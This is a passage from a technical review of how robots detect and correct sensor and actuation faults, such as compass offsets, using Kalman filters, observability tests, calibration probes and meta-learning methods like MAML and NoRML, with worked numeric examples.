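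The theorem does not cover the choice between a correct and an incorrect compass correction. Covariate diversity implies that each option is best in some conditions, but the incorrect correction is worse both uphill and downhill. To represent an advantage that is the same everywhere, engineers would add a constant 1 to x. Covariate diversity then fails, because one option could have the better estimate in all conditions. The theorem also requires conditions that don't depend on earlier actions, but a robot's steering partly determines what it encounters next.

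Greedy learning may still succeed when the assumption fails. Bastani and colleagues cite a comparison on 524 datasets from medicine, language, sensors and other fields, in which greedy learning beat a wide range of exploring algorithms on more than 400. They also propose an algorithm that learns greedily, tests whether its estimates are improving as fast as they should, and explores only if they are not. If the operator forbids action noise, the same test could trigger a fixed probe or a call to a technician.

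### Exploration learned in simulation

Normal operation may never reach the situations that would reveal the best behavior. *Overcoming the Sim-to-Real Gap* (Wagenmaker, Huang and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a task that works like a combination lock. The robot has two actions to choose from at each step, and it reaches the decisive situation only by choosing one particular action every time. The policy that was best in simulation always chooses the other. Even a robot that picks every action at random makes 20 correct choices in a row only about once in a million attempts.

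Wagenmaker and colleagues therefore train a set of *exploration policies* in simulation to reach many different situations. They argue that touching an object in various ways requires less precision than completing a task with it, so exploration is more likely to work despite the simulator's errors. These policies then collect data on the real robot, and an algorithm learns the task from that data.

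One test used a real Franka arm that had to push a puck to the edge of a table. A policy trained in simulation with varied friction failed on the real arm, and it still failed in all six runs after further training with its own data. With data from 15 exploration policies, the arm solved the task in all six runs.

The paper also proves that the number of real runs needed can grow polynomially with task length, whereas simpler methods need exponentially many. The guarantee requires a very accurate simulator. Even with two actions, ten steps and four features describing the situation, the simulator's transition probabilities must be within about 0.001 percentage points of the real ones. The number of runs needed also grows with the 16th power of task length, so the theorem is little help in estimating how many a real robot would need.

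An operator who permits tested behaviors might allow the exploration policies, but the guarantee also depends on the robot taking random actions after them. Wagenmaker and colleagues prove that without those random actions, the data can be insufficient to find the best policy, no matter how many runs the robot makes. Their arm experiment also used a learning algorithm that randomizes its actions. Methods that learn in simulation how to adapt from a few trials may need less variation.

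There is less reason to explore for a compass offset than for the combination lock, because every meter of ordinary driving provides evidence of the offset when the beacons work. Exploration is more valuable for faults that normal work seldom reveals, such as a laser scanner that misses obstacles only on the left when every route in the yard turns right.

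## Can the robot find and cancel the fault from ordinary operation?

The most direct remedy for a faulty sensor is to estimate its error and subtract the estimate from every reading. The policy then receives readings like those it was trained on, so it can stay unchanged. For the simulated humanoid with false joint angles, correcting the offsets while keeping the policy frozen reduced the deviation in its footsteps from more than a meter to less than 3 centimeters.

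The difficulty lies in finding the error. The yard robot can do it during normal driving as long as its beacons work.

### Comparing the compass with the direction of travel

A wheeled robot normally moves in the direction in which it points. If it drives straight from beacon position p₁ to p₂, it can therefore estimate the compass offset as

δ̂ = reported heading − direction from p₁ to p₂

Suppose the compass reads 40° throughout the drive, but the beacons show that the robot moved in a direction of 25°. The estimate δ̂ is 15°, and the software subtracts 15° from every later compass reading before passing it to the policy.

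Noise in the positions limits the accuracy. As in the example with one remembered step, a typical sideways error σ in each position makes an estimate over a distance d wrong by about

√2 · σ / d radians

With σ at 1 meter and d at 50 meters, this is √2/50 radians, or 1.6°. If the beacons later fail and the robot has to drive 100 meters by dead reckoning, this error makes it miss the post by 2.8 meters. With the uncorrected compass, it would miss by 26 meters.

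The more accurate the position measurements, the less the robot has to drive to estimate an offset. Misiek and colleagues' satellite receiver was accurate to about 1.4 centimeters with a correction signal and 1.5 meters without it. By the formula, estimating an offset to within 1° would take just over a meter of driving with the signal and about 125 meters without it. In their analysis, the researchers used the direction of travel to align the robot's gyroscope heading with north. They updated the alignment only while the robot drove roughly straight ahead. A robot turning on the spot hardly changes its position, so the direction between successive positions is mostly noise.

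The robot can also fit a straight line through all the positions along the way instead of using just two. At one meter per second and ten positions per second, 50 meters of driving provide 500 positions. If the position errors were independent, the line's direction would have an error of only 0.18°. Real position errors often persist for several seconds, so the improvement is smaller.

The robot can measure a constant compass offset δ even on a winding route. The offset rotates the whole dead-reckoned path by δ, so δ is the angle between the displacement computed by dead reckoning and the displacement between two independently measured positions. Wagner, Blankenau and colleagues (2023), in *A Robust Localization Solution for an Uncrewed Ground Vehicle*, used this method on an off-road vehicle that worked without satellite positions. The vehicle obtained its independent positions by matching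 laser scans and camera images to aerial maps.

Their heading came from a gyrocompass, which finds north by sensing the earth's rotation. They chose it because the motors of an electric vehicle disturb a magnetic compass. But after a 15-minute startup procedure it was consistently accurate only to about 3°, roughly ten times worse than its specification, so the software estimated the remaining offset from displacements of more than 50 meters. It used a position only if the estimated uncertainty had recently fallen, a sign that the map matching was working, and it averaged the results over time. The published formula computes the angle between the displacements with an arccosine, which gives the size of the offset but not its sign, so a program also has to work out which displacement lies to the left of the other.

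### Updating the estimate with a Kalman filter

The robot can refine its estimate after every stretch of driving. A *Kalman filter* does this by weighing each new measurement against the current estimate according to how uncertain each is. For this purpose, engineers treat the offset as part of the state, alongside the position and heading. If the beacons provide a direction of travel, the part of the filter that concerns the offset reduces to a few lines. Let P be the variance of the current estimate, R the variance of a new measurement z, and q the variance that slow drift adds between measurements:

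P ← P + q

K = P / (P + R)

δ̂ ← δ̂ + K · (z − δ̂)

P ← (1 − K) · P

The gain K determines how far the estimate moves toward the new measurement. Suppose the robot starts with δ̂ = 0 and a typical uncertainty of 20°, so P is 400. Each 50-meter stretch gives a measurement with a typical error of 1.6°, so R is 2.56. With no drift, the first gain is 0.99, and a measurement of 15.8° moves the estimate to 15.7°. The second gain is 0.50, so a measurement of 14.1° moves the estimate to 14.9°, with a typical error of 1.1°.

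The choice of q matters when the fault changes. With q = 0, the filter does little more than average all measurements, so if the bracket slips by another 10° after 100 stretches, the estimate will have covered only half of the change after 100 more. If q allows for half a degree of drift per stretch, the gain settles at about 0.27. The filter then corrects four fifths of a sudden change within five stretches, but the estimate's typical error stays at about 0.8°.

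A Kalman filter can correct only the errors that its designers included in the state. *Technical Report of Auriga's 1:10 Scale Autonomous Vehicle Robot* (2026) describes a filter that estimates a small car's heading and the constant error of its gyroscope. The filter uses the compass as the reference for both and has no state for a compass offset. The estimated heading approaches the compass heading with a time constant of about 1.5 seconds, so if the compass read 15° too high, the estimate would have nearly the same error within about five seconds.

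The report calculates a typical heading error of 0.26° for this filter. That figure covers only the random noise in its model, so it would still be 0.26° if the compass were 15° off. The gyroscope correction would still eventually be right, because a constant compass offset doesn't change how fast the reported heading turns.

### When the readings cannot reveal an offset

Whether an offset leaves any trace in the readings is a mathematical question, and for linear systems it has an exact answer. Suppose the state x and the readings y follow

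x(t+1) = A · x(t)

y(t) = C · x(t) + D · b

where b is the constant offset and D determines which readings it affects. Suppose also that the readings would reveal the state if there were no offset. The offset can then remain hidden exactly when some state x and some nonzero offset b satisfy

A · x = x and C · x + D · b = 0

The first equation means that x stays the same from step to step. The second means that the offset cancels the effect of x on every reading. Adding x to a healthy robot's state and the offset to its sensors therefore leaves all its readings unchanged, now and at every later step. Known commands don't help distinguish this robot from the healthy one, since they affect both equally.

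When a robot measures its heading only with a compass, A, C and D are all 1, and a state change of −15° with an offset of +15° satisfies both equations. For example, one robot might face 40° with an accurate compass, while another faces 25° with a compass that reads 15° too high. Both compasses read 40°, and after both robots turn right by 30°, both compasses read 70°. Adding a gyroscope doesn't distinguish the robots because it measures only the turn, which is the same for both.

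The robot can also use the beacons to measure its direction of travel, which the compass offset doesn't affect. Adding this reading replaces the second equation with two, x + b = 0 for the compass and x = 0 for the direction of travel. Together they require b to be zero, so no offset can remain hidden. The robot has to be driving, because a stationary robot has no direction of travel.

Engineers usually write the test as a matrix rank. *Model-plant mismatch learning offset-free model predictive control* (2020) gives a version, credited to Pannocchia and Rawlings, that also allows the constant error to act on the motion. It adds that a robot can't identify more constant errors this way than it has measured outputs. If every reading may have an offset, the test simplifies to checking that A has no eigenvalue equal to 1 (Heinze Faro, Nie and Trodden, *Offset-Free Data-Driven Predictive Control*,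 2026). With such an eigenvalue, some part of the state stays wherever it is put, so a constant offset can't be told apart from a change in that part.

This is why a robot can detect an offset in a pole's angle sensor from ordinary motion, but not an offset in a compass. Because of gravity, the cart has to keep accelerating to hold the pole steady only when the pole leans. If the reported angle stays at zero while the cart has to accelerate at 1.73 meters per second squared, the sensor must be about 10° off. A robot on a flat yard moves the same way whichever direction it faces, so its motion can't show which way is north.

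A position offset is as hard to find as a compass offset, because a robot behaves the same way two meters further east. Fei and colleagues tested a drone whose reported position was off by 50 centimeters. A conventional controller with fault detection but no spare sensor had a typical position error of 48 centimeters, so it evidently followed the false position. The learned network's error was only 7 centimeters. It had trained only on hovering at one fixed point, so it may have learned to keep the drone's speed near zero and give little weight to the reported position. That strategy wouldn't help a drone that has to fly somewhere.

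The controller built by Heinze Faro and colleagues estimates a constant error in the output and adjusts its commands until the *measured* output reaches the target. This works if the error is a real disturbance, such as a load that pulls an arm down. If the sensor is wrong, the controller brings the false reading to the target, which is what the yard robot already does when its compass shows the direction of the post. For a sensor fault, the controller has to subtract the estimated error from the reading and bring the corrected value to the target.

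### Faults that look like a compass offset

The beacons show that the reported heading and the direction of travel differ, but the compass may not be the cause. Crooked wheels that always carry the robot 15° to the left of where it points also give δ̂ = 15°. Mistaking one fault for the other doesn't harm steering, because the same correction works for both.

Which fault is present does matter if the robot also uses the heading to place obstacles on a map. The scanner measures directions relative to the robot's body, and with crooked wheels the compass reports the body's direction correctly. Subtracting 15° from the heading would then misplace an obstacle ten meters away by 2.6 meters on the map. In that case, the software should correct the steering but leave the heading used for the map unchanged. Measuring the direction to a landmark at a known position would show which fault is present,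 because that measurement depends on where the body points and not on how the robot moves.

Wind can look like a compass offset until the robot changes direction. Suppose a drone flies north at 10 meters per second through air that moves west at 2.7 meters per second. It travels 15° to the left of its heading, so its software estimates that the compass reads 15° too high and steers 15° to the right. On the way north, this nearly cancels the drift. When the drone turns back south, the wind and the correction both move it to its right, so it flies about 29° off course, compared with 15° without the correction. A side slope can cause the same error in a wheeled robot that slips downhill.

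A turned compass bracket or crooked wheels produce the same mismatch after the robot turns around, whereas wind or a slope produces the opposite one. *A Nonlinear Observability Analysis of Ambient Wind Estimation with Uncalibrated Sensors* (2021) similarly shows that flying animals and drones with uncalibrated sensors can't determine the wind's direction without changing course or orientation. A turn makes calibration possible in principle, but a single rapid turn may not be enough in practice because the calculation depends on how quickly the rates of change themselves vary.

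*AWEsome* (2017), a test platform for aircraft that generate electricity from wind, separated airspeed sensor error from wind by flying in circles. The aircraft flew several full circles at a constant reported airspeed of 17 meters per second while its ground speed was measured from satellite positions. Wind increases the ground speed on one side of the circle and reduces it on the other, while an airspeed sensor error has the same sign all the way round. A fit to these measurements confirmed the airspeed reading and found a wind of 0.42 meters per second.

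Even a full circle doesn't always let the robot tell a compass fault from wind by comparing heading with direction of travel. The motor described earlier, whose magnetic field points forward and has a fifth of the earth's strength, makes the compass read 11.3° too low when the robot faces east and 11.3° too high when it faces west. A drone with a perfect compass shows the same two mismatches in a wind that blows south at a fifth of its airspeed. But the wind also slows the drone when it flies north and speeds it up when it flies south, while the magnet doesn't affect its speed.

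| Cause | Mismatch after the robot turns around | Further evidence | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turned compass bracket | Same | Known landmarks appear in the wrong direction | Subtract δ̂ from every heading |
| Crooked wheels | Same | Known landmarks appear in the right direction | Adjust the steering only |
| Wind or side slope | Opposite | Speed over the ground changes with direction | Estimate the drift and aim against it |
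| Magnet on the robot | Opposite | Measured field strength changes with direction | Subtract the magnet's field |

Sometimes a robot does not need to distinguish between two causes of error. *Stochastic High Fidelity Autonomous Fixed Wing Aircraft Flight Simulator* (2023) notes that a magnetic sensor's own constant error is indistinguishable from the field of a magnet fixed to the aircraft. Both add the same kind of vector to the measured field, so one subtraction corrects both. The weak motors and faulty wheel sensors from the first section are harder to handle because they also look alike but require different corrections.

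### Compass errors that change with heading

Normal routes may not reveal how a compass error changes with heading. Suppose the magnet's field points to the robot's left instead of forward, again at a fifth of the strength of the earth's field. The compass then reads 11.3° too high when the robot faces north and 11.3° too low when it faces south. If the robot has only driven within 20° of north, the error has varied only between 10.0° and 11.5°. With a measurement error of 1.6°, the robot would fit a constant offset of about 11°. Correcting for that offset would work well until the robot turned south to drive home, when the correction would double the error to about 22°.

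A full turn avoids this mistake and doesn't require beacons. An electronic compass computes the heading from two horizontal components of the magnetic field, one along the robot and one across it. When a robot with a healthy compass turns once on the spot, a plot of one component against the other is a circle centered on zero. A magnet on the robot shifts the circle's center, and soft iron can stretch the circle into an ellipse. Sadeghi and Amiri fit an ellipse to readings from a rotation about one axis, using the sensor's measured tilt, and use the fit to correct the readings.

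But this calibration can't detect a turned bracket, because rotating the compass on the robot moves every point along the circle, and a full turn still traces the same circle. The robot can use the full turn to find the errors that vary with heading, then use its direction of travel to find the constant error that remains.

Large robots can be awkward to calibrate. *Analytic Bipedal Walking with Fused Angles and Corrective Actions* (2020), on humanoid robots, describes a full calibration in which someone turns the robot in all directions, including upside down. If an earlier full calibration is still roughly right, turning the robot around while it stays upright is enough to refresh it, because the robot mostly uses its compass in that position.

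Other methods calibrate during operation. The earth's magnetic field stays fixed while the robot turns, so in the robot's frame it should rotate in the opposite direction, at the rate the gyroscopes measure. The field from a magnet on the robot stays constant in that frame, so the two can be told apart. *Online 3-Axis Magnetometer Hard-Iron and Soft-Iron Bias and Angular Velocity Sensor Bias* (2022) builds a Kalman filter on this principle. The filter has 15 states: three for the true field, nine for the magnetic errors and three for the gyroscope errors. It doesn't need a known heading or very large rotations, which may be impossible for a full-size vehicle.

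A related method calibrated the headings of the underwater vehicle in Monterey Bay. *Full Magnetometer and Gyroscope Bias Estimation using Angular Rates* reports that the method reduced the heading error on the second dive from 34.19° to less than 3.41°. An older method found no solution on the first dive, so an operator should check that a calibration has succeeded before applying it to the readings.

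The yard robot can collect calibration data during ordinary operation if its routes cover all headings. Otherwise it needs permission for a fixed probe, such as driving one slow circle in an empty corner.

### Detecting a fault

A robot shouldn't correct a healthy sensor because of noise. Fault detection usually relies on a *residual*, the difference between a sensor's reading and the value predicted from the other sensors and a model of the robot. If the residual exceeds a threshold, the software reports a fault.

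For the yard robot, the residual is the reported heading minus the direction of travel. With a typical noise of 1.6° over 50 meters, engineers might set the threshold at three times the noise, or 4.9°. A 15° offset would then almost certainly trigger an alarm after the first 50 meters, but a 3° offset would do so on only about an eighth of 50-meter stretches. Averaging over nine separate stretches reduces the noise to a third and the threshold to 1.6°, so the robot would almost always detect the 3° offset, but only after 450 meters.

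The rate of false alarms depends on how often the software tests for a fault. Normally distributed noise exceeds three standard deviations in 0.27 percent of cases. With the threshold set there, a test every 50 meters gives one false alarm in about 18 kilometers, while ten independent tests per second would give one about every 37 seconds. A higher threshold reduces false alarms but lets larger faults go unnoticed. Fei and colleagues warn that a badly designed detector can cause both delays and false alarms, and that either can greatly impair control.

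Some tests work only for particular faults. The filter in *Technical Report of Auriga's 1:10 Scale Autonomous Vehicle Robot* compares the measured strength of the magnetic field with the known strength at that location, and a difference indicates a motor or steel nearby. This test can't detect a turned bracket, which leaves the strength unchanged. It can also miss the forward-pointing motor magnet, which raises the horizontal strength by only 2 percent when the robot faces east, even though the heading is then 11.3° off. The magnet raises the strength by 20 percent when the robot faces north, where the heading is correct.

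An alarm doesn't identify which sensor is wrong. If two compasses differ by 15°, at least one is faulty, but you need a third to tell which. Fei and colleagues note that a conventional estimator without a spare sensor can detect a failed attitude sensor but can't recover the true attitude.

Software can give a suspicious reading less weight instead of raising an alarm. Wagner and colleagues do this for wheel slip. Their filter raises the uncertainty of a wheel-speed reading in steps as the reading gets further from the current speed estimate. They also cap this uncertainty so that accelerometer errors can't pull the speed estimate too far from the wheel readings. Without such a cap, a filter can reject the wrong sensor. For example, if a faulty compass has already shifted the heading estimate by 15°, the correct direction of travel looks suspicious.

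A sensor fault can make a safety monitor fail along with the policy. Suppose a separate program stops the yard robot whenever its estimated position is outside the yard. If that estimate comes from the same dead reckoning and faulty compass that the policy uses, the program may let the robot drive onto the road because its estimated position is still beside the post. Similarly, an emergency brake that depends on a rotated scanner may check for obstacles 15° to the side of the robot's path. A monitor that shares the policy's sensors can protect against the policy's errors, but protecting against a sensor fault requires a separate sensor, such as a contact bumper or an independent position receiver.

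### A 30-step probe for robot arms

A short planned movement may help identify a fault when normal operation provides too little information. *Probing Invisible Actuation Shifts for Test-Time Calibration of Visuomotor Policies* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) introduces such a probe for robot arms controlled by large pretrained policies. The method, PEA (Probe, Estimate, Act), corrects actuation faults. It doesn't correct sensor faults as it stands, because it assumes that the arm's measurements of its own movement are accurate.

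The method describes each of the arm's six directions of movement and rotation with a simple formula:

motion(t) = k · g · command(t − d) + β

Here k is the normal response to a command, g is 1 for a healthy arm, d is a delay in steps, and β is a constant drift, for instance from a heavy load. Before each task, the arm makes the same movement of 30 steps:

1. It waits for two steps.
2. In each of the six directions in turn, it moves forward for two steps and back for two.
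3. It closes and opens the empty gripper, which takes four steps.

The forward and backward commands add up to zero. If the arm ends up away from its starting point, the displacement is therefore 30 · β, whatever the gain and delay. A program then compares the response in each direction with a recording T from a healthy arm. For each possible delay from zero to three steps, it computes the scale factor that gives the best fit,

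α(d) = Σ motion(t) · T(t − d) / Σ T(t − d)²

and it keeps the delay at which the scaled recordings explain most of the measured motion. The drift doesn't distort the result, because the recording also adds up to zero. A correction learned from 800 simulated probes converts α into the gain g, since the real controller doesn't respond in exact proportion to its commands.

From then on, the software divides each of the frozen policy's commands by g and adds a constant to cancel the drift. It can't undo a delay, so it lets the arm finish each batch of commands before the policy receives the next observation.

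Liu and colleagues tested this on ten simulated tasks with six faults absent from the method's calibration data: a controller that was too stiff or too soft, a downward pull of 15 or 30 newtons, and a delay of one or two steps. With these faults, the correction raised the average success rate of one policy, Cosmos-Policy, from 61.0 to 89.7 percent, and that of a second policy from 63.5 to 89.0 percent. The correction did no harm when the arm had no fault.

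Much of the accuracy came from the design of the movement, and in this case, at least, ruling out random movements did no harm. With the same simple estimator, the average error in the gains was 1.8 percent for a 30-step probe that moved in one direction at a time, and 12.9 to 14.8 percent for three 30-step probes that mixed directions, two of them random. A rival calibration based on 500 random steps raised success under the six faults to only 71.8 percent, and it lowered success on the fault-free arm from 98 to 74 percent.

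The evidence from real hardware is weak. With a 200-gram weight on the arm, a policy succeeded in 4 of 10 trials without PEA and 8 of 10 with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.17). These trials also used an additional trained component to handle changes in the camera view.

The probe also carries some risk. In simulation, it normally moved the hand by about 2 centimeters, but with the 30-newton load the hand moved more than 11 centimeters from its starting point. Engineers therefore have to leave room for movement caused by the fault as well as for the planned movement.

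PEA also provides the clearest measured examples of misdiagnosis. When the fault was a delay, a version that estimated only the gain returned a wrong gain, sometimes a negative one, which reverses the commands. The delays had hardly affected the uncorrected policy, which still succeeded in 98 and 92 percent of attempts, but with the wrong correction it succeeded in none.

In another test, Liu and colleagues rotated the arm's horizontal commands by 30°, which resembles driving with a compass offset. PEA roughly halved the success rates, from 27 to 14 percent on one set of tasks and from 29 to 15 percent on another. PEA's formula has no term for rotation. An arm told to move 10 centimeters along one axis moves 8.7 centimeters along it and 5 centimeters sideways. PEA compares only the motion along the commanded axis, so it should estimate a gain of about 0.87 and enlarge the commands by 15 percent,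 still in the wrong direction. The sideways motion was in the data and would have revealed the angle. The researchers suggest detecting such mismatches before applying a correction. One way would be to measure how much of the probe's motion the fitted formula fails to explain, and to skip the correction if that amount is too large.

### A similar probe for the compass

The yard robot could use the same principle if it has a correct position. It drives five meters forward and then five meters in reverse without turning. Let m be the true displacement that its wheels produce on the way out, and w the displacement from wind or slope during each leg. The beacons measure

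first leg = m + w

second leg = −m + w

Half the sum is w, and half the difference is m. Subtracting the direction of m from the reported heading gives the compass offset, unaffected by any steady drift. With a beacon error of 10 centimeters, the estimate is off by about 1.4°. Crooked wheels would still look like a turned bracket, because the robot would reverse along the same slanting line. Measuring a magnet's effect would require data from more headings.

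For a sensor fault, the software corrects the policy's input instead of its output, subtracting δ̂ from the heading that the policy receives. The larger difference is that PEA can rely on the arm's intact position sensors, whereas the compass can't measure its own error, so the robot needs another reference. If the beacons are off as well, every movement on open ground, including driving forward and back, produces the same readings with a faulty compass as with a healthy one.

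## Can a robot learn in simulation how to adapt from a few trials?

Engineers have to decide what kind of sensor error to look for before a program can subtract it. Liu and colleagues' probe did harm when the fault was a rotation, because their formula had no term for rotation. *Meta-learning* leaves more of this decision to training. The policy faces one simulated fault after another, makes a few trial runs with each, and is scored on how well it performs afterward, so it can learn how to adapt as well as how to do the task.

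### MAML trains for performance after an update

Many of these methods build on model-agnostic meta-learning, or MAML, which Finn, Abbeel and Levine introduced in 2017. Yang, Caluwaerts and colleagues (2019), in *NoRML*, explain how it works with reinforcement learning. Let W be the list of the policy's parameters. With fault i present, the robot makes several runs, or *rollouts*, with these parameters and then takes a single policy gradient step:

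W_i = W + α · Σ A(s, a) · ∇ log π_W(a | s)

This is the *inner update*. The sum covers every time step of the rollouts, and α is the step size. A(s, a) is the *advantage* of an action, meaning the reward that followed it minus the reward the critic predicted for that situation. The update makes actions that turned out better than predicted more likely.

The robot then makes further rollouts with the adapted parameters W_i, and the *outer update* changes the starting parameters:

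W ← W + β · Σ ∇_W J_i(W_i)

Here J_i is the expected return with fault i, β is another step size, and the sum covers the faults in the current batch. The algorithm takes the gradient with respect to W, so it has to compute how a small change in the starting parameters would alter the result of the inner update. The starting policy may perform badly, as long as one update turns it into a good one. If α is zero, the policy never adapts, and the procedure reduces to domain randomization. Yang and colleagues implemented their comparison with domain randomization this way.

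In the yard robot example with correct beacons, the compass is off by 15° in an unknown direction, and the robot can adjust only its steering correction μ. The outer update has to find a starting value for μ and a step size α. Earlier, two runs with deviations of +5° and −5° gave a gradient of 0.045 meters per degree, with a sign that depended on the direction of the fault. If training settles on μ = 0 and α = 333, a single inner update moves μ by 15° in the correct direction.

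Such a large step also magnifies noise. With a typical beacon error of 10 centimeters, a correction learned from two runs would be off by about 7°. Using twelve pairs of runs would reduce the correction's error to about 2°.

### NoRML replaces the reward with a learned function

MAML needs rewards after deployment, when they may be missing. Yang and colleagues give the example of a walking robot whose reward came from a tracking system that measured the distance it had walked. Their method, No-Reward Meta Learning (NoRML), uses this inner update:

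W_i = W + c + α · Σ A_ψ(s, a, s′) · ∇ log π_W(a | s)

A_ψ is a small neural network with parameters ψ. It receives the policy's input s, the action a, and the next input s′, and its output replaces the advantage. Both s and s′ may contain false readings. The term c is a *parameter offset*, a list of numbers learned in training that is the same for every fault and is unrelated to a sensor's offset. The paper writes the last term with a plus sign in one equation and a minus sign in others, which makes no difference in principle because A_ψ can learn to output values of either sign.

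Training in the simulator repeats these steps:

1. Draw ten tasks, each with its own fault.
2. Make 25 rollouts per task with parameters W, and record s, a and s′ at every step, but no rewards.
3. Compute the adapted parameters W_i for each task.
4. Make 25 rollouts per task with the adapted policy, this time with rewards.
5. Change W, c and ψ so that the adapted policies would earn more.

The simulator's reward therefore shapes A_ψ during training, but the robot doesn't need that reward after deployment. The network only has to produce numbers that make the inner update useful, so it doesn't have to predict rewards correctly, and its output can differ greatly from the true advantage.

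Including s′ lets the network compare a command with its result. If a command should have moved the yard robot toward the post but its beacon position moved to the left, the network can detect the mismatch from the three inputs. Under dead reckoning, the inputs look the same for every compass offset, so NoRML makes the same update for all of them. MAML could still adapt in that case if it received an independent reward, such as a signal from the charging post when the robot docks. Doing without the reward is convenient, but the reward can be the only evidence of a fault.

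### Three tests in simulation

The first test is the closest to the compass problem. A point in a plane has to move from (0, 0) to (1, 0). It observes its true position and chooses each movement, but the simulator rotates every movement by an unknown angle, drawn from the full circle for each task. A compass offset has the same effect on a robot with correct beacons. A fixed policy without memory can't overcome the rotation when the angle can have any value.

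NoRML learned to adapt. In the version where the reward at each of ten steps was the negative distance to the goal, the adapted policies reached a total reward of up to −0.4, an average distance of 0.04 from the goal. Without the parameter offset, neither NoRML nor MAML got above −1, an average distance of 0.1. When Yang and colleagues plotted A_ψ for movements from the starting point without any rotation, it formed a smooth curve that peaked in the direction of the goal, although the network never receives the reward.

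They then made the reward sparse. The point received −1 for each step until it came within 0.1 of the goal, up to a limit of 100 steps. Every unsuccessful run earned −100, so MAML could not use the rewards to distinguish between those runs. MAML's performance dropped sharply, while NoRML's learning curve stayed similar and it still adapted.

This test doesn't show that NoRML uses data efficiently. NoRML used 25 rollouts, but the movements contained no noise, so a program could have computed the rotation exactly from one command and the movement that followed.

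The second test has an actual sensor fault. A cart balances a pole, and the pole's reported angle is off by a constant between −10° and 10°. This error tends to make an unadapted controller drive the cart off the track. Yang and colleagues lengthened the required balancing time from 4 to 10 seconds. NoRML and MAML both reached the maximum score, but NoRML did so after less training. NoRML without the parameter offset did not reach a high score, and domain randomization failed.

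Yang and colleagues' conclusion that the task requires adaptation may be too strong. With the linear controller described earlier, the cart can come to rest on the track despite a 10° offset if the ratio k_θ/k_x is below 13.7 meters per radian. A fixed controller that responded strongly to the cart's position might therefore succeed, provided the pole stayed up while the cart moved to its resting place. The result shows that domain randomization did not find such a controller in the same amount of training.

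In the third test, Yang and colleagues sometimes swapped the commands to the two hip joints of the half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, as a wiring mistake might. They also removed the runner's position and forward speed from the observations. NoRML clearly outperformed MAML. Domain randomization reached a final return similar to NoRML's, but it produced a less stable gait, with the body rocking much more.

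The best NoRML policy for the cheetah still performed reasonably well after adapting from a single rollout, whereas MAML needed at least five for a similar result. However, the hips had only two possible wirings, both seen in training, so the rollout only had to show which one was present. One rollout may not be enough to estimate a compass offset that can have any value.

### NoRML still needs exploration

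NoRML adapts without a reward, but it still uses random actions. Yang and colleagues found that the policies that gathered the data tended to vary their movements widely, while the adapted policies moved more consistently and went straight to the goal. The parameter offset c encourages this difference because it is added only after the rollouts. W can therefore specialize in gathering data, and W + c is already more cautious before the correction for the particular fault.

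The variation is necessary because, as in the earlier steering example, the policy gradient depends on the difference between each action a and the policy's choice μ. If every action equals μ, the parameters that determine μ change only by c, which is the same for every fault, so the robot can't adapt to its own fault.

The standard procedure needs 25 rollouts with action noise, so an operator who forbids that noise can't use NoRML as published. On a real cart-pole, someone would also have to set the pole upright after each fall.

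The formula requires actions to differ from μ, but the differences need not be random. Engineers could try training the same networks with a fixed sequence of small deviations, so that the rollouts serve as probes. For robot arms, Liu and colleagues got more accurate estimates from an orderly probe than from random movements. Yang and colleagues did not test a fixed sequence, so it is not known whether NoRML would learn to use one.

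### Updating a model while the robot works

A robot can avoid exploratory rollouts by adapting a model of its own movements instead of its policy. Nagabandi, Clavera and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Adapt in Dynamic, Real-World Environments Through Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network to predict the next state from the current state and action. At every time step, the robot does the following:

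1. It updates the model with one gradient step that reduces the prediction error over the last M time steps.
2. A planner tries out many sequences of actions in the updated model and looks for one that earns a high reward.
3. The robot carries out only the next action, restores the model's original parameters, and starts again.

Meta-training chooses the original parameters so that one such update gives accurate predictions for the next few steps. In the simulated tests, M was 16 or 32. Adaptation needs no reward, because the robot can check its predictions against the next readings. The planner, however, needs a reward function to compute rewards from the predicted states.

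Nagabandi and colleagues tested the method on a small six-legged robot with one motor for the legs on each side. They collected about 30 minutes of driving data on each of three surfaces: carpet, styrofoam and turf. The robot then had to follow set paths under each of four conditions that had not occurred in training: with a leg missing, on a slope, while pulling a load, and with a miscalibrated estimate of its own position and orientation. The adapting robot followed its paths much better than one with an ordinary fixed model, and better than one that updated an ordinary model during use.

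The miscalibrated estimate is a sensor fault on a real robot. If the error was in the reported heading, the task closely resembled the yard robot's problem with working beacons. The paper shows the robot's path but doesn't give the size of the error, so the result can't be compared with a 15° compass offset.

During these tests, the robot took only actions that its planner had selected for the task. The planner on the real robot tried random sequences only in the model, so a ban on random exploration after deployment would allow this. The training data, however, came from an earlier, supervised phase in which one policy chose actions at random and a second kept the robot inside the test area.

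Using only a few dozen time steps lets the robot react quickly but limits its accuracy. At one meter per second and ten steps per second, the yard robot covers 3.2 meters in 32 steps. With a beacon error of 10 centimeters, the direction calculated from the first and last positions would be off by about 2.5°. Because the robot restores the original parameters at every step, it also can't average the compass error over a longer drive as a Kalman filter does.

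### Correcting a drone's path from 50 data points

Yel and Bezzo (2021), in *A Meta-Learning-based Trajectory Tracking Framework for UAVs under Degraded Conditions*, also adapted a model, but left the drone's controller as it was and changed the path that the controller received. They trained a network with MAML to predict the drone's next position. After takeoff, the software updated the network with the first 50 data points of the flight. Whenever the network predicted that the drone would stray to one side, the software moved the requested path to the other side by

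shift = κ_p · (predicted deviation) + κ_d · (its change) + κ_i · (sum of deviations so far)

where the three κ's are fixed positive numbers.

The fault was a constant error in the commanded roll angle, so the drone leaned too far to one side. Yel and Bezzo trained the network on flights with five different errors and report three test flights with other errors and speeds.

| Size of roll error | Average deviation without correction | Average deviation with correction |
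|---|---|---|
| 0.05 radians | 116 cm | 10.23 cm |
| 0.14 radians | 55.78 cm | 8.09 cm |
| 0.17 radians | 79.73 cm | 12.39 cm |

These are large improvements from data that the drone gathered while flying its task, but the network may not account for all of them. The last term of the shift keeps growing while the drone stays on one side of its path, so this term can remove a steady deviation without any prediction. Yel and Bezzo compared their method only with the unmodified controller, not with a shift computed from past deviations alone.

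The drone also had intact sensors, and a motion-capture system supplied its position. If that position had been wrong, the same correction would have guided the drone along the wrong path.

### Adapting to a changed camera from three images

For a camera fault, it may be enough to adapt the part of the policy that processes images. Luo, Sorokin and Ha (2020), in *A Few Shot Adaptation of Visual Navigation Skills to New Observations*, divided a simulated robot's policy into two networks. The perception network reduces each camera image to as few as two numbers, and the inference network turns those numbers into movements. After a change to the camera, only the perception network adapts. It learns to turn each new image into the numbers that the original network would have produced from the original view of the same place.

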